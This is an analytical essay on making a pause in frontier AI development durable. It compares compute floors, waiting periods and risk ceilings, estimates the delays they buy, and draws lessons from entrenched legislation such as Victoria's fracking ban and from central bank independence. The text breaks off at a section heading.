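- A temporary pause on improving frontier models, for example by requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference for outside customers.
- Compute floors, under which at least 70% of a company's compute goes to outside customers and 25% to published safety research. That leaves 5% for capability research.
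- A lag on the models that companies use for AI research, which would have to be at least nine months old.
- A risk ceiling of perhaps 1% existential risk per company per month, as judged by independent assessors.

The project would start with the simple pause and then move on to either the floors or the lag. It regards the risk ceiling as the best option in principle but the hardest to run, partly because companies would press the assessors to find their models safe. Limits on compute shares are cruder, but officials who ignore violations are easier to catch.

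The 70% floor has a political advantage because it moves chips into work that earns revenue. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a lab that spends 64% of its compute on capability research and 19% on serving customers. After reallocation, research gets 19% and customers get 51%, so the lab has more than two and a half times as much compute to sell. If every lab did this at once, prices would probably fall, and investors who had paid for future models would still be unhappy. The lab could also switch the chips back very quickly, which makes this a cheap way to hold a stockpile like the one in the earlier example.

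Companies could evade the floors by having an outside firm generate training data on "customer" compute and send it back. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban them from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data. Because the line between safety and capability research is blurred, companies could also use their safety share for capability research. The publication rule discourages this, since a company would pay for all of the research and then give the results to its competitors. But the rule gives companies a reason to keep their best methods out of safety experiments, which could make the experiments less useful. The project suggests a floor of about 5% at first, rising to 25% if the arrangement works.

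In a fuller version of the reallocation proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how auditors might check this. Companies would log every job, classify it by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. An error of six percentage points would let a company under a 15% cap use 21%.

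*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares these four options with a pause that moves the freed research compute to safety work, and with a safety floor that takes compute from customers rather than from capability research. To enforce a lag, inspectors must observe which model the researchers use, and to enforce compute floors, they must check how companies classify their compute. A risk ceiling requires them to assess the hazard itself, which nobody can measure directly. A ceiling fixes the risk and lets the delay vary, while rules that fix compute shares make the dates of new capabilities predictable but leave the risk uncertain.

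Gan, an economist, asks whether a regulator could promise both a risk ceiling and a maximum delay. The maximum is 12 months, the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would need to catch up if the United States halted. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection, so safety research must halve the hazard about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all compute devoted to safety, so the research takes at least 17.2 of the 30 months available (18 at full speed plus the 12 of delay). The regulator could not keep both promises if safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes. Scher and colleagues think a US pause might buy only about six months, in which case safety research would have to be at least 72% as productive as Gan assumes.

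One policy that can keep both promises is to do the safety research first and then repeat the original development path. At the lowest safety-research productivity for which this works, the policy cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the five-year value of AI services, including all of the value from the first two years. Such a pause would be very hard to maintain through an election. At the productivity Gan assumes, the version with the smallest loss needs only 7.5 months of safety research, and customers lose 4.1% of the five-year value. These numbers depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

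### Waiting periods and the delays they buy

The waiting period in Amodei's proposed legislation would burden customers much less. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. An agency could then lengthen the period substantially. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), who wants development stopped, likens this to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through fog near a cliff.

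Such a rule needs a clear starting date. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that the developer file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor. Until the waiting period ends, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. Auditors would compare each version with the last model to complete its wait, so a developer couldn't escape the rule through a series of small upgrades. An auditor could release a named version early in an emergency, but only to deal with a specific incident.

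Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* to estimate how much time these measures would gain. The table also includes Larsen and Dean's rough estimate for a cap on research compute.

| Measure | Milestone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run, while other research continues | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
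| 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | Superhuman AI Researcher | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait from January 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher | about 2 months |
| 60–90 day wait from January 2027 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 3.5–5 months |
| 15% cap on capability research compute from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | about 1 year |

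A Superhuman AI Researcher matches the best humans at AI research and can fully automate it. Top-Expert-Dominating AI can do nearly all white-collar work. Takeoff is the period in which AI increasingly speeds up its own improvement. The first row corresponds to Anthropic's decision to postpone its next large training run, and Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates that delay.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same model separately with superintelligence as the milestone and found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They conclude that the waiting period would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

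All of these figures depend on a forecast of very fast progress. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) reports that the AI Futures model's median date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI is July 2027. The model assumes that compute grows by about 180% a year regardless of AI progress. In ronbodkin's alternative version, AI improves more slowly at judging whether a result will hold up in real use, and the median date is February 2029. The estimates for the 60–90 day wait also assume that the wait covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. The uncertainty around each median is wide.

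A cap on research compute slows progress at once, while a deployment lag has most of its effect later, when AI does more of the research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) favors combining them if politics allows. If a government can get only one, the lag would probably survive longer than the cap but delay progress less.

### How much progress piles up behind a limit

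Each design lets an overhang build up while the limit is in force. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn that under Pachocki's idea of limiting pretraining loss, researchers would keep finding better algorithms without using them at full scale, and rivals could steal those algorithms. Under compute floors, the overhang is the chips that companies can return to research. Under a waiting period, it is the finished models that developers can't yet use for research.

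The size of the eventual jump is disputed. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if two conditions hold. First, the limit must end suddenly or somebody must evade it. Second, developers must be able to return to roughly where they would have been without it. If governments loosen the limit gradually, the first condition fails.

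Gan's equations can give a sense of scale, although Gan uses them for a different purpose. In the scenario, compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. A lab at full speed needs 18 months to go from fully automated coding to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Suppose it does no capability research for the first 12 months, while its stock of chips keeps growing, and then returns to its usual share. It finishes at month T, where

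2^(T/12) − 2^(12/12) = 2^(18/12) − 1

This gives a T of about 23, so a 12-month halt delays the final milestone by only about five months. If the stock of chips also stopped growing for those 12 months, the delay would be the full 12 months. Any algorithms discovered during the halt would shorten the delay further.

The lab in this example also makes all of its progress in 11 months of active development instead of 18, which leaves less time to study each new level of capability. Larsen and colleagues accept this drawback, but they think an overhang makes a limit harmful only when the faster progress later outweighs the time gained earlier. They add that a limit may last or end gradually, in which case the jump would never happen.

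Overhang also makes a pause harder to keep. After 12 months, the lab in the example could do research twice as fast as it could have at the start, which would make lifting the pause much more attractive. The AI Futures Project compares unused compute to "dry tinder" and has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with it in an international agreement. Freezing the supply of chips would also reduce the problem, but it would turn chip makers and builders into opponents.

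### Which losses a later government could not undo

A pause that ends early is harder to restore if developers have since built something dangerous. Barnett, who also helped write the draft treaty, lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Barnett's rating | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of autonomous models |
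| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training across many small clusters; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; influence of AI companies; states' refusal of international verification; weak deterrence and enforcement |

A few chips can run a model that took tens of thousands to train. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and no country can prove to another that it has deleted every copy. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, a restored pause would have to control inference as well as training, so inspectors would need to find even the small clusters that the treaty does not now cover. Barnett's category of catastrophically dangerous models includes those that could do much of the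 work of building a dangerous successor.

Most of the political pathways are reversible or could at least be repaired with effort. A government could recover from a year of successful lobbying, but it could not recall what companies had built and released during that year. Temporary reversals of a pause may therefore do permanent damage, so even a short exemption for a frontier training run is a reason for concern.

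The ratings are Barnett's own judgments, without dates or probabilities. Barnett admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to tell in advance that a model is capable enough to be dangerous, and concludes that governments should act early. Taken alone, that argument could justify a pause at almost any time. It is more persuasive for the less disruptive preparations Barnett recommends, such as tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated and steering small buyers toward cloud services. None of these stops anyone from training a model today, so fewer companies have a reason to fight them.

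## Choosing a legal form that is hard to undo

Pauses with identical wording can last for very different lengths of time, depending on their legal form. A president can cancel an executive order in an afternoon, while undoing a constitutional amendment takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the agreement of 38 states. Legal forms that are harder to undo generally also take longer to adopt.

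### What it takes to end each form

This table ranks the main options under US law, starting with the easiest to end. The times are rough.

| Form | Who must act to end it | Time needed | What courts can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Managers or the board | Days | Little, unless the company promised it in a contract |
| Executive order or permit freeze | Whoever issued it, or a successor | A day | Strike it down if it lacks legal authority; rarely force anyone to keep it |
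| Annual budget rider | Nobody, since it lapses unless Congress renews it | Up to a year | Almost nothing |
| Treaty | The president, by giving notice | Often three months to a year | They have usually stayed out |
| Agency rule | The agency, after public comment | One to two years | Restore a rule if the agency repealed it without good reasons |
| Statute | Both houses and the president | Months, if the votes exist | Strike it down if unconstitutional, but not prevent repeal |
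| Constitutional amendment | Two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states | Years | Enforce it against ordinary laws |

The treaty ranks low because leaving one is much easier than joining. Ratification takes two-thirds of the Senate, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own authority, and in 1979 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to Jimmy Carter's termination of a defense treaty with Taiwan. The main protection against withdrawal is how other countries would react. A pause is safer if Congress also passes a law to carry out the treaty, because that law stays in force after a withdrawal until Congress repeals it.

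Agency rules can be hard to repeal because the agency has to justify the change. The Reagan administration scrapped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in 1981, but the Supreme Court set the repeal aside two years later because the agency hadn't explained it adequately. An agency ending a compute limit would similarly have to address the evidence it had used to justify the limit. However, Congress can overturn a recent rule with simple majorities and the president's signature. Export control rules are also largely exempt from public comment and court review, so officials can withdraw them as quickly as they issue them.

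A budget rider lapses unless Congress renews it, so inaction favors opponents of the restriction. Congress renewed a rider against offshore drilling for more than two decades, but both houses had to agree to it every year.

### What a US president can do about compute

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold in force anywhere, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. It required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP but did not cap their size. President Trump revoked it on taking office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. California's legislature passed a bill with a compute threshold in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The European Union put its threshold in legislation, the AI Act, which no single official can revoke.

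In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (September 2024), Belfield described frontier AI regulation as US government policy. Belfield sketched how the duty to report a training run might grow into a duty to get approval for it, and expected the existing structures to create pressure to close loopholes. Four months later, the executive order that imposed the reporting duty was revoked. Such pressure may well exist, but it needs a legal form that lasts long enough for companies and officials to build their routines around it.

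Export controls, which the government used against Anthropic in 2026, are probably the strongest tool a president has today. But they govern what leaves the country or reaches foreign nationals, so they are poorly suited to limiting a training run in an American data center. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. In 2022 it held that agencies need clear authorization from Congress for decisions of vast economic significance. A president who capped domestic training by order might therefore lose in court before a successor could cancel the cap. Belfield suggests giving the newest chips only to companies that accept oversight. This would be strong leverage, but applying it to domestic buyers would probably also require a statute.

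A legal form that is easy to undo can undermine a pause even before anyone revokes it. In the earlier stockpiling example, firms kept capacity ready whenever they put the chance of an early end above 0.3. That chance would be higher than 0.3 from the start for an executive order signed a year before a close election in which the challenger promises to cancel it.

### Why a legislature cannot simply forbid repeal

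Each legislature has the same powers as the last, so it can repeal whatever its predecessor passed, including a clause that forbids repeal. In 1920, for example, the Privy Council, then Australia's final court of appeal, held that Queensland's parliament could amend the state's constitution merely by passing a later law that was inconsistent with it (Piggott-McKellar, 2018, *Digging for Trouble*).

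One way legislators have made laws harder to undo is to require a supermajority for repeal. In the US Congress, this requirement is weak if it appears only in a statute, because each house sets its own rules and a later majority could probably disregard it. Most repeals already need 60 votes in the Senate because of the filibuster, but a majority of senators can change that rule too. A supermajority requirement in a constitution is stronger, provided that the constitution itself is hard to amend.

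An automatic procedure makes the limit continue or change unless legislators vote to stop it. Congress used this method to close military bases. A commission drew up a list of closures, which took effect unless Congress rejected the whole list. A compute cap could fall each year in line with measured gains in algorithmic efficiency, so keeping it strict wouldn't require a new vote. Legislators could still abolish the procedure, but they would have to do so openly.

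If a pause is backed by contracts or property rights, the government can still repeal it but may have to pay compensation. In 1996 the Supreme Court held the US government liable for breach of contract after Congress changed accounting rules that regulators had promised to savings banks. A contract with a frontier developer would do little to protect a pause, because both sides could agree to cancel it once they wanted to resume training. It would be better to sign with someone who loses if the pause ends, such as a customer who has bought long-term access to chips that the pause diverted from training. Property rights can also make a pause harder to start, since builders with approved permits may demand compensation.

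### Victoria's fracking ban

The Australian state of Victoria has tried to prevent an ordinary majority from repealing its ban on fracking, which means injecting fluid underground at high pressure to release oil or gas. It banned fracking and coal seam gas mining by ordinary law in 2017. At the 2018 election, the Labor government promised to put both bans in the state constitution. The purpose, according to the Premier of Victoria's *Backing The Science, Protecting Farmers And Boosting Jobs* (2020), was "to make it harder for future Liberal and National governments" to endanger farming.

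Pallas (2020), the state's treasurer, set out the bill's terms in *Constitution Amendment (Fracking Ban) Bill 2020*. Repealing or changing the bans would take three-fifths of all members in each house. Cutting the penalties, exempting some of the people covered or shrinking the area where the bans apply would take the same majority, so the amendment protects the bans from being weakened as well as repealed. Victorian Legislation's *Constitution Amendment (Fracking Ban) Bill 2020* (2020) records that both houses passed the bill by that majority. The bill was introduced in March 2020 and received royal assent in March 2021, a day less than a year later. On the day it introduced the bill, the government also introduced one to restart conventional onshore gas, which gave the industry something in return.

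The special-majority requirement may not be legally binding. Piggott-McKellar explains that Australian states get their power to bind later parliaments from section 6 of the Australia Act 1986, which covers only laws about the "constitution, powers and procedures" of parliament itself. A fracking ban doesn't seem to qualify, so an ordinary majority might be able to repeal it. Even where section 6 applies, the clause that requires the special majority must itself be protected, or a later parliament can repeal that clause by ordinary majority and then repeal the policy.

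Courts have upheld such locks when they did concern parliament. According to *Referendums in New South Wales*, the state passed a law in 1929 requiring a referendum to abolish its upper house. When members introduced bills the next year to repeal the requirement and abolish the house, the state's Supreme Court and then the High Court held that a referendum was necessary.

Labor stayed in office until November 2026, so no hostile government could test the fracking lock. During Labor's second term, Energy News Bulletin's *Vic opposition mulls frac-ban reversal* reported that the Liberal leader, Matthew Guy, would consider ending the bans if elected, but he lost. In July 2026 the next Liberal challenger, Jess Wilson, promised to "throw open the door" to onshore gas exploration, and Environment Victoria's *Higher prices and more pollution* (2026) warned that companies could use the exploration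 to look for gas to frack. The Liberals ruled out lifting the ban, according to Times News Group's *Liberals rule out fracking, back gas exploration*. Labor was still raising the possibility that they would lift it in October, in the Premier of Victoria's *Backing Victorian Gas To Keep Prices Low* (2026).

Wilson's Liberal–National Coalition then won by a landslide. The Queenslander's *Premier launches laws blitz buoyed by election record* (2026) gives it at least 62 of the 88 lower-house seats, more than the 53 needed for three-fifths. Panahi, in *Victoria's self-harming fracking ban was clueless constitutional abuse*, had wished "good luck" to any government seeking three-fifths of both houses, and the Coalition now has it in the lower house. The upper house has 40 seats (*2026 Victorian state election*), so repeal would take 24 votes there. One Nation, a smaller conservative party, will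 probably hold the balance of power, so the Coalition would need votes from outside its ranks even for a simple majority.

Wilson's priorities for the first 100 days include reversing a ban on gas appliances in new homes. International Business Times' *Victorian Opposition Vows to Scrap Labor's Gas Appliance Ban Within 100 Days* (2026) had reported this as a campaign pledge. Reversing the fracking ban is not among the priorities that The Queenslander lists. The Coalition supported that ban before Labor entrenched it in the constitution. Walsh (2017), announcing a joint gas policy with Guy, promised to keep it, and most of the opposition later voted for the amendment. Entrenchment may have discouraged the Coalition from reconsidering the ban, but support from both sides is the simpler explanation, and it would have protected an ordinary statute too.

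Victoria's earlier entrenched guarantee of state-provided water services may offer a clearer test. Wilson wants to privatize Melbourne Water for 99 years, and if that plan conflicts with the guarantee, courts may have to decide whether such a policy lock is legally binding.

### Veto players

In political science, a veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the law. Suppose each veto player has a 30% chance of favoring a given change in any year, independently of the others, and that the odds are the same for adopting a pause as for repealing it.

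| Veto players | Chance of repeal each year | Chance of lasting ten years | Average wait to adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 3% | 3 years |
| 2 | 9% | 39% | 11 years |
| 3 | 2.7% | 76% | 37 years |

Adding the third veto player nearly doubles the chance that a pause lasts ten years, but it more than triples the wait for one, to 37 years. AI is advancing so fast that waiting that long is the same as having no pause.

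Other fracking bans follow the same pattern. In South Australia, a Labor premier wanted to end a ten-year moratorium early. Particle.news' *SA Move to Lift South East Fracking Ban Stalls in Upper House* reports that the Liberals and One Nation pledged to vote against it, which left Labor short of votes. An ordinary law with no special protection against repeal was enough to stall the move, because the upper house also had to agree. Nova Scotia, a Canadian province whose legislature has only one chamber, lifted a ban that had lasted more than a decade. Global News' *Nova Scotia Premier Tim Houston says fracking opponents are drowning out other* (2026) reports that public consultations began more than a year later.

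In practice, veto players are rarely independent. A landslide can hand several of them to one party, and a change in public opinion can move them all. The United States adopted Prohibition by constitutional amendment in 1919 and repealed it in 1933. But this tendency to move together also makes it possible to pass durable laws. After a serious AI accident, both houses and the president might come to support a pause within weeks, and all three would then have to change their minds to repeal it. Supporters of a pause would therefore benefit from drafting a bill before such an accident.

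### Whether it is fair to bind later voters

Opponents of Victoria's amendment mostly objected to the method. A member of the upper house argued in The Spectator Australia's *How Daniel Andrews can still control Victoria* (2021) that a constitution should set out how voters choose a parliament and what powers it has. On this view, a government that writes its policies into the constitution keeps ruling after voters have removed it. Another member, Limbrick, moved to delay the bill until a committee had studied the "legal and democratic consequences" (Victorian Legislative Council, *Constitution Amendment (Fracking Ban) Bill 2020*, 2021), but the house voted the motion down.

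The practice can also spread. Victoria later used the same 60% rule to keep its state electricity company under public control, as Clayton Utz's *State Electricity Commission enshrined* describes. If every government protects its favorite policies this way, elections will decide less and less. Michael Kirby, then a High Court judge, pointed to the extreme case of a parliament using a bare majority to require 99% for any future change.

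The usual answer to the claim that any binding rule is undemocratic is a good one. Constitutions and treaties already bind people who never voted for them, and a supermajority rule only slows change. Patten, another upper-house member, told the chamber that entrenchment did not make the ban impossible to remove. This answer is less convincing when a narrow majority passes a rule that only a larger one can undo, so a government should need the same majority to lock in a pause as its successors would need to remove it. Victoria met that standard, and had first put the promise to voters.

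Lifting an AI pause can also bind later voters, and more tightly than a constitution does, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once copies have spread. Harm from delay can also be irreversible, most obviously for people who die waiting for a treatment that better AI would have found. The case for a lock therefore depends on how likely irreversible harm from a dangerous model is compared with irreversible harm from delay, which people disagree about when they adopt a pause under deep uncertainty.

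That disagreement is a reason to make some parts of a pause harder to undo than others. Chip registers, reporting duties and inspectors' powers are useful whether the compute limit later tightens or ends, so they belong in a statute at least. The limit should be easier to change. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends pairing any threshold with a mechanism for updating it, and the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission adjust its threshold without a new law.

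Victoria's wording would be a poor model for a compute cap, because a 10²⁶ FLOP training run will produce a far more capable model in twenty years, while fracking will be much the same activity. If every change took three-fifths of each house, just over two-fifths of one house could stop the rest from lowering an outdated cap. Requiring three-fifths only for loosening the cap would avoid this, but the same minority could then prolong a pause after the danger had turned out to be exaggerated. So that requirement needs an exception for changes that meet a test written into the law in advance.

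How quickly a legal form can be adopted also matters. Belfield thinks the institutions needed to govern frontier AI may take years or decades to build, and a constitutional amendment could easily come too late. A government that has the legal authority could begin with an executive order and replace it with a statute before the next election.

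## Deciding who may lift the pause: evidence from central banks

Even if a law protects a pause well, somebody has to decide when to loosen the limit. Politicians have reasons to loosen it too soon, so economists have proposed delegating the decision to a body that politicians do not direct day to day. Central banks are the best-studied example of delegation. Many governments have given them control of interest rates, and economists have studied for decades whether this lowers inflation and how often politicians still interfere.

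### Appointing someone stricter than the public

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, argued for the strict central banker mentioned earlier, who dislikes inflation more than most people do. The public knows that such a banker will resist the temptation to create surprise inflation, so people expect less inflation, and inflation is lower as a result. But the banker will also do too little to protect jobs during a large economic shock, such as a jump in oil prices.

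A simplified version with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Let n be employment relative to its normal level, and let s be a shock that reduces it:

n = (π − πᵉ) − s

As before, π is inflation and πᵉ is expected inflation. Society would like n to be 2, and its loss is (n − 2)² + π². The banker minimizes (n − 2)² + wπ², where w is above 1 if the banker is stricter than society. The banker sees the shock s before acting but takes expectations as given. The banker therefore chooses π = (πᵉ + s + 2)/(1 + w). Shocks average out to zero, so the public expects inflation of 2/w and is right on average. Employment falls by w/(1 + w) times the shock.

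| Banker's dislike of inflation | Average inflation | Share of a shock that falls on jobs | Society's loss, small shocks (σ = 1) | Society's loss, large shocks (σ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as society's (w = 1) | 2 | 50% | 4.5 | 16.5 |
| Twice as strong | 1 | 67% | 1.6 | 14.9 |
| Four times as strong | 0.5 | 80% | 0.9 | 17.3 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 100% | 1.0 | 25.0 |
| Same as society's, but with a target of −2 instead of 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 12.5 |

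The losses exclude a constant that no banker can change, and σ is the typical size of a shock. A banker four times as strict as society does far better than one who shares its views when shocks are small, but slightly worse when they are large. Rogoff proved that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

The arrangement in the last row avoids the drawback. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* finds that a central banker with ordinary views does better than Rogoff's strict one if the government sets the inflation target just far enough below the ideal rate to offset the temptation to inflate.

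In a pause, the shocks would be surprises about AI, such as proof that a danger was exaggerated. A board of people who fear AI far more than the public does would hold the limit well in quiet times but react too slowly to such news. Lawmakers might do better to appoint people with ordinary views and give them a cap somewhat below the one lawmakers actually want, because a number in a statute is easier to check than a nominee's private fears. To choose that number, lawmakers would have to guess how far pressure will push the cap up, which is difficult.

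### Whether independence lowers inflation

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, open with a scene from a children's book in which Frog puts the cookies in a box, ties it with string and leaves it on a high shelf, while Toad keeps pointing out that they could get it down again. To find out how well such restraints work, they scored the central bank laws of up to 72 countries from 1950 to 1989 on 16 features, such as the governor's term of office and limits on lending to the government.

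More legal independence for the central bank went with lower inflation in the 21 industrial countries, but not in the 51 developing countries. There, how often the governor changed was a better guide, with higher inflation in countries that replaced governors more often. The law apparently did not describe well what happened in practice. Only two countries, West Germany and the Philippines, had laws that unequivocally put price stability first, and Philippine inflation still came close to 50% in 1984.

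Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared sixteen rich countries. Those with politically controlled central banks tended to have higher and more variable inflation, but the study found little sign that political control affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates. It therefore did not find the drawback of independence that Rogoff predicted, although sixteen countries are too few to rule it out.

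A correlation like this doesn't prove that independence lowers inflation. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* reports the objection that causation may run the other way, because countries that want stability create independent central banks. In 1997 Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron accounted for other possible explanations, such as a country's openness to trade and its public debt, and found that independence then explained little. Adam Posen argued that the real cause was the financial sector's political influence. Lenders lose from inflation because borrowers repay them in money that buys less, so where lenders are politically strong, they secure both an independent central bank and low inflation. If Posen is right, copying the central bank without a strong lobby behind it would achieve little.

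Reforms offer a better test than comparisons between countries, because researchers can see what changed afterwards. *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) predicts that reform will have the most effect where politicians face moderate constraints. Where constraints are strong, inflation is usually low already. Where they are weak, politicians can ignore the new law, as in Zimbabwe, which gave its central bank more independence in 1995 and later suffered very high inflation. The data broadly fit this pattern. Reform had no visible effect in the most constrained countries and reduced inflation in the middle group. The results for the least constrained countries were too uncertain to distinguish them from the middle group. Acemoglu and colleagues also warn that governments often reform the central bank as part of a wider effort to reduce inflation, so the reform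 may not explain the whole fall.

"When Does Policy Reform Work?" also found some evidence of a "seesaw effect", in which politicians who lose one policy tool use another instead. Colombia and Argentina made their central banks independent in the early 1990s, and inflation fell while government spending rose as a share of the economy. A government that has handed over control of large training runs could likewise subsidize research on algorithms, or build data centers to use when the limit ends.

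Later datasets, including one by Davide Romelli, track changes in central bank laws over time. But new laws can take a long time to have any effect. *Central Bank Reform, Liberalization and Inflation in Transition Economies*, by Cukierman, Miller and Neyapti, covers 26 formerly socialist economies. On average, these countries gave their new central banks far more legal independence than rich countries' central banks had in the 1980s, but that independence made no difference to inflation in the early stages of liberalization.

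Independence probably helps when politicians already face consequences from other institutions for ignoring the law. That is mildly encouraging for a compute authority in an established democracy, but a reason not to rely on one elsewhere.

### How often politicians interfere, and what it costs

Binder (2024), in *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence*, searched country reports for signs that governments were pressuring 118 central banks. About 39% of the banks faced pressure at least once between 2010 and 2019, almost always for looser policy. In an average quarter, 6% faced pressure, with a peak of 14% in early 2019. The true figures could be higher because the reports may miss quiet pressure. Central Banking's *Some central banks report pressure to change monetary policy* found in a 2025 survey that around 15% of central banks had faced pressure over policy or had other concerns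 about their independence.

Legal independence was almost unrelated to how often a bank came under pressure. Turkey's central bank ranked around the 90th percentile for legal independence but faced pressure in 60% of quarters. Governments rarely change the law. One explanation, from *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence*, is that a populist government willing to fight in public can often win concessions from a nominally independent bank without changing its legal status. Political conditions seem to matter more. *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (Binder 2021) found that pressure was more likely where the executive was nationalist or left-wing, or where checks and balances or electoral competition were weak.

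Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, went through presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings and calls with officials of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Richard Nixon had 160 of them, while the Clinton administration had 6. Many such contacts are innocent, since a president may want advice in a recession. To isolate political pressure, Drechsel looked for periods when contacts and prices rose while interest rates fell. The main reference point was late 1971, when Nixon pressed Fed chair Arthur Burns to help the economy before an election.

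Drechsel estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raises prices by about 7% over the following decade. He found little sign of any gain in output or employment. His method assumes that pressure raises prices at first, so the interesting findings are the size and duration of the increase. Prices also rose strongly when he used simpler methods and when he added Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s.

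Pressure also raised inflation more than an ordinary cut in interest rates did. Drechsel thinks this is because people can see the pressure and adjust their expectations. Binder similarly found that inflation tended to rise after an episode of pressure even when the central bank reportedly resisted. In the same way, a few speeches by a president attacking a compute authority might be enough to start the stockpiling described earlier, even if its board never voted to lift the pause.

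### The White House against the Federal Reserve

In August 2025 Donald Trump became the first president in the Fed's 111-year history to try to fire one of its governors. He cited an allegation that the governor, Lisa Cook, had committed mortgage fraud before joining the board, which she denies. The Fed's seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president may remove them only "for cause".

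Lower courts kept Cook in office while she challenged the decision, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court let their order stand by five votes to four. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that courts can review a president's reasons and that "cause" must meet a substantial threshold, which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. Cook was also entitled to see the evidence and respond before any removal. The court did not decide whether the allegation, if true, would be enough.

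On the same day, the court took this protection away from members of the Federal Trade Commission. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that a six-to-three majority overruled a 1935 precedent, and that the president can now probably fire members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The majority in Cook's case justified the Fed's exception by saying that the Fed resembles the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had also kept out of presidential control. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

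The White House has since tried again to remove Lisa Cook. By August it had begun a formal for-cause process, which only one president, William Howard Taft, has completed (Campbell, *To fire Cook from the Fed, Trump looks to channel Taft*, 2026). In October Trump set up a committee to investigate her, made up of his chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, and two other Trump appointees or nominees (PBS News, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*, 2026). Its hearing is set for 14 December (EconoTimes, *Lisa Cook Declines Dec. 14 Hearing in White House Removal Inquiry*, 2026). Cook has refused to take part, and her lawyer called the panel a façade for a decision already made (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026). If Trump fires her afterwards, the courts will have to decide what counts as cause.

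Even a successful removal might not get Trump a more obedient board. Irwin (2026), in *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now*, points out that the Senate must confirm any replacement, and that the Democrats, who won control of it in November, will probably block nominees they consider too close to the White House. Jerome Powell has also stayed on as a governor after handing over the chair to Kevin Warsh. He, Cook, Michael Barr and Philip Jefferson remain from the Biden years and hold four of the seven seats. The courts, the Senate's power to reject nominees, and terms long enough to outlast a president have together protected the board so far.

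A US compute authority would probably lack the protection that saved Cook. The Supreme Court treats an agency as exercising executive power whenever it enforces a law against private parties, and limiting how much compute companies may use is clearly enforcement of that kind. Early Congresses never created a comparable agency. Giving the job to the Fed would be risky, because the court defended the Fed's independence only as a tradition in monetary policy. The Congressional Research Service lists some tools that Congress still has, including Senate confirmation, quorum requirements and supermajority votes within the agency.

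### What happened to climate agencies

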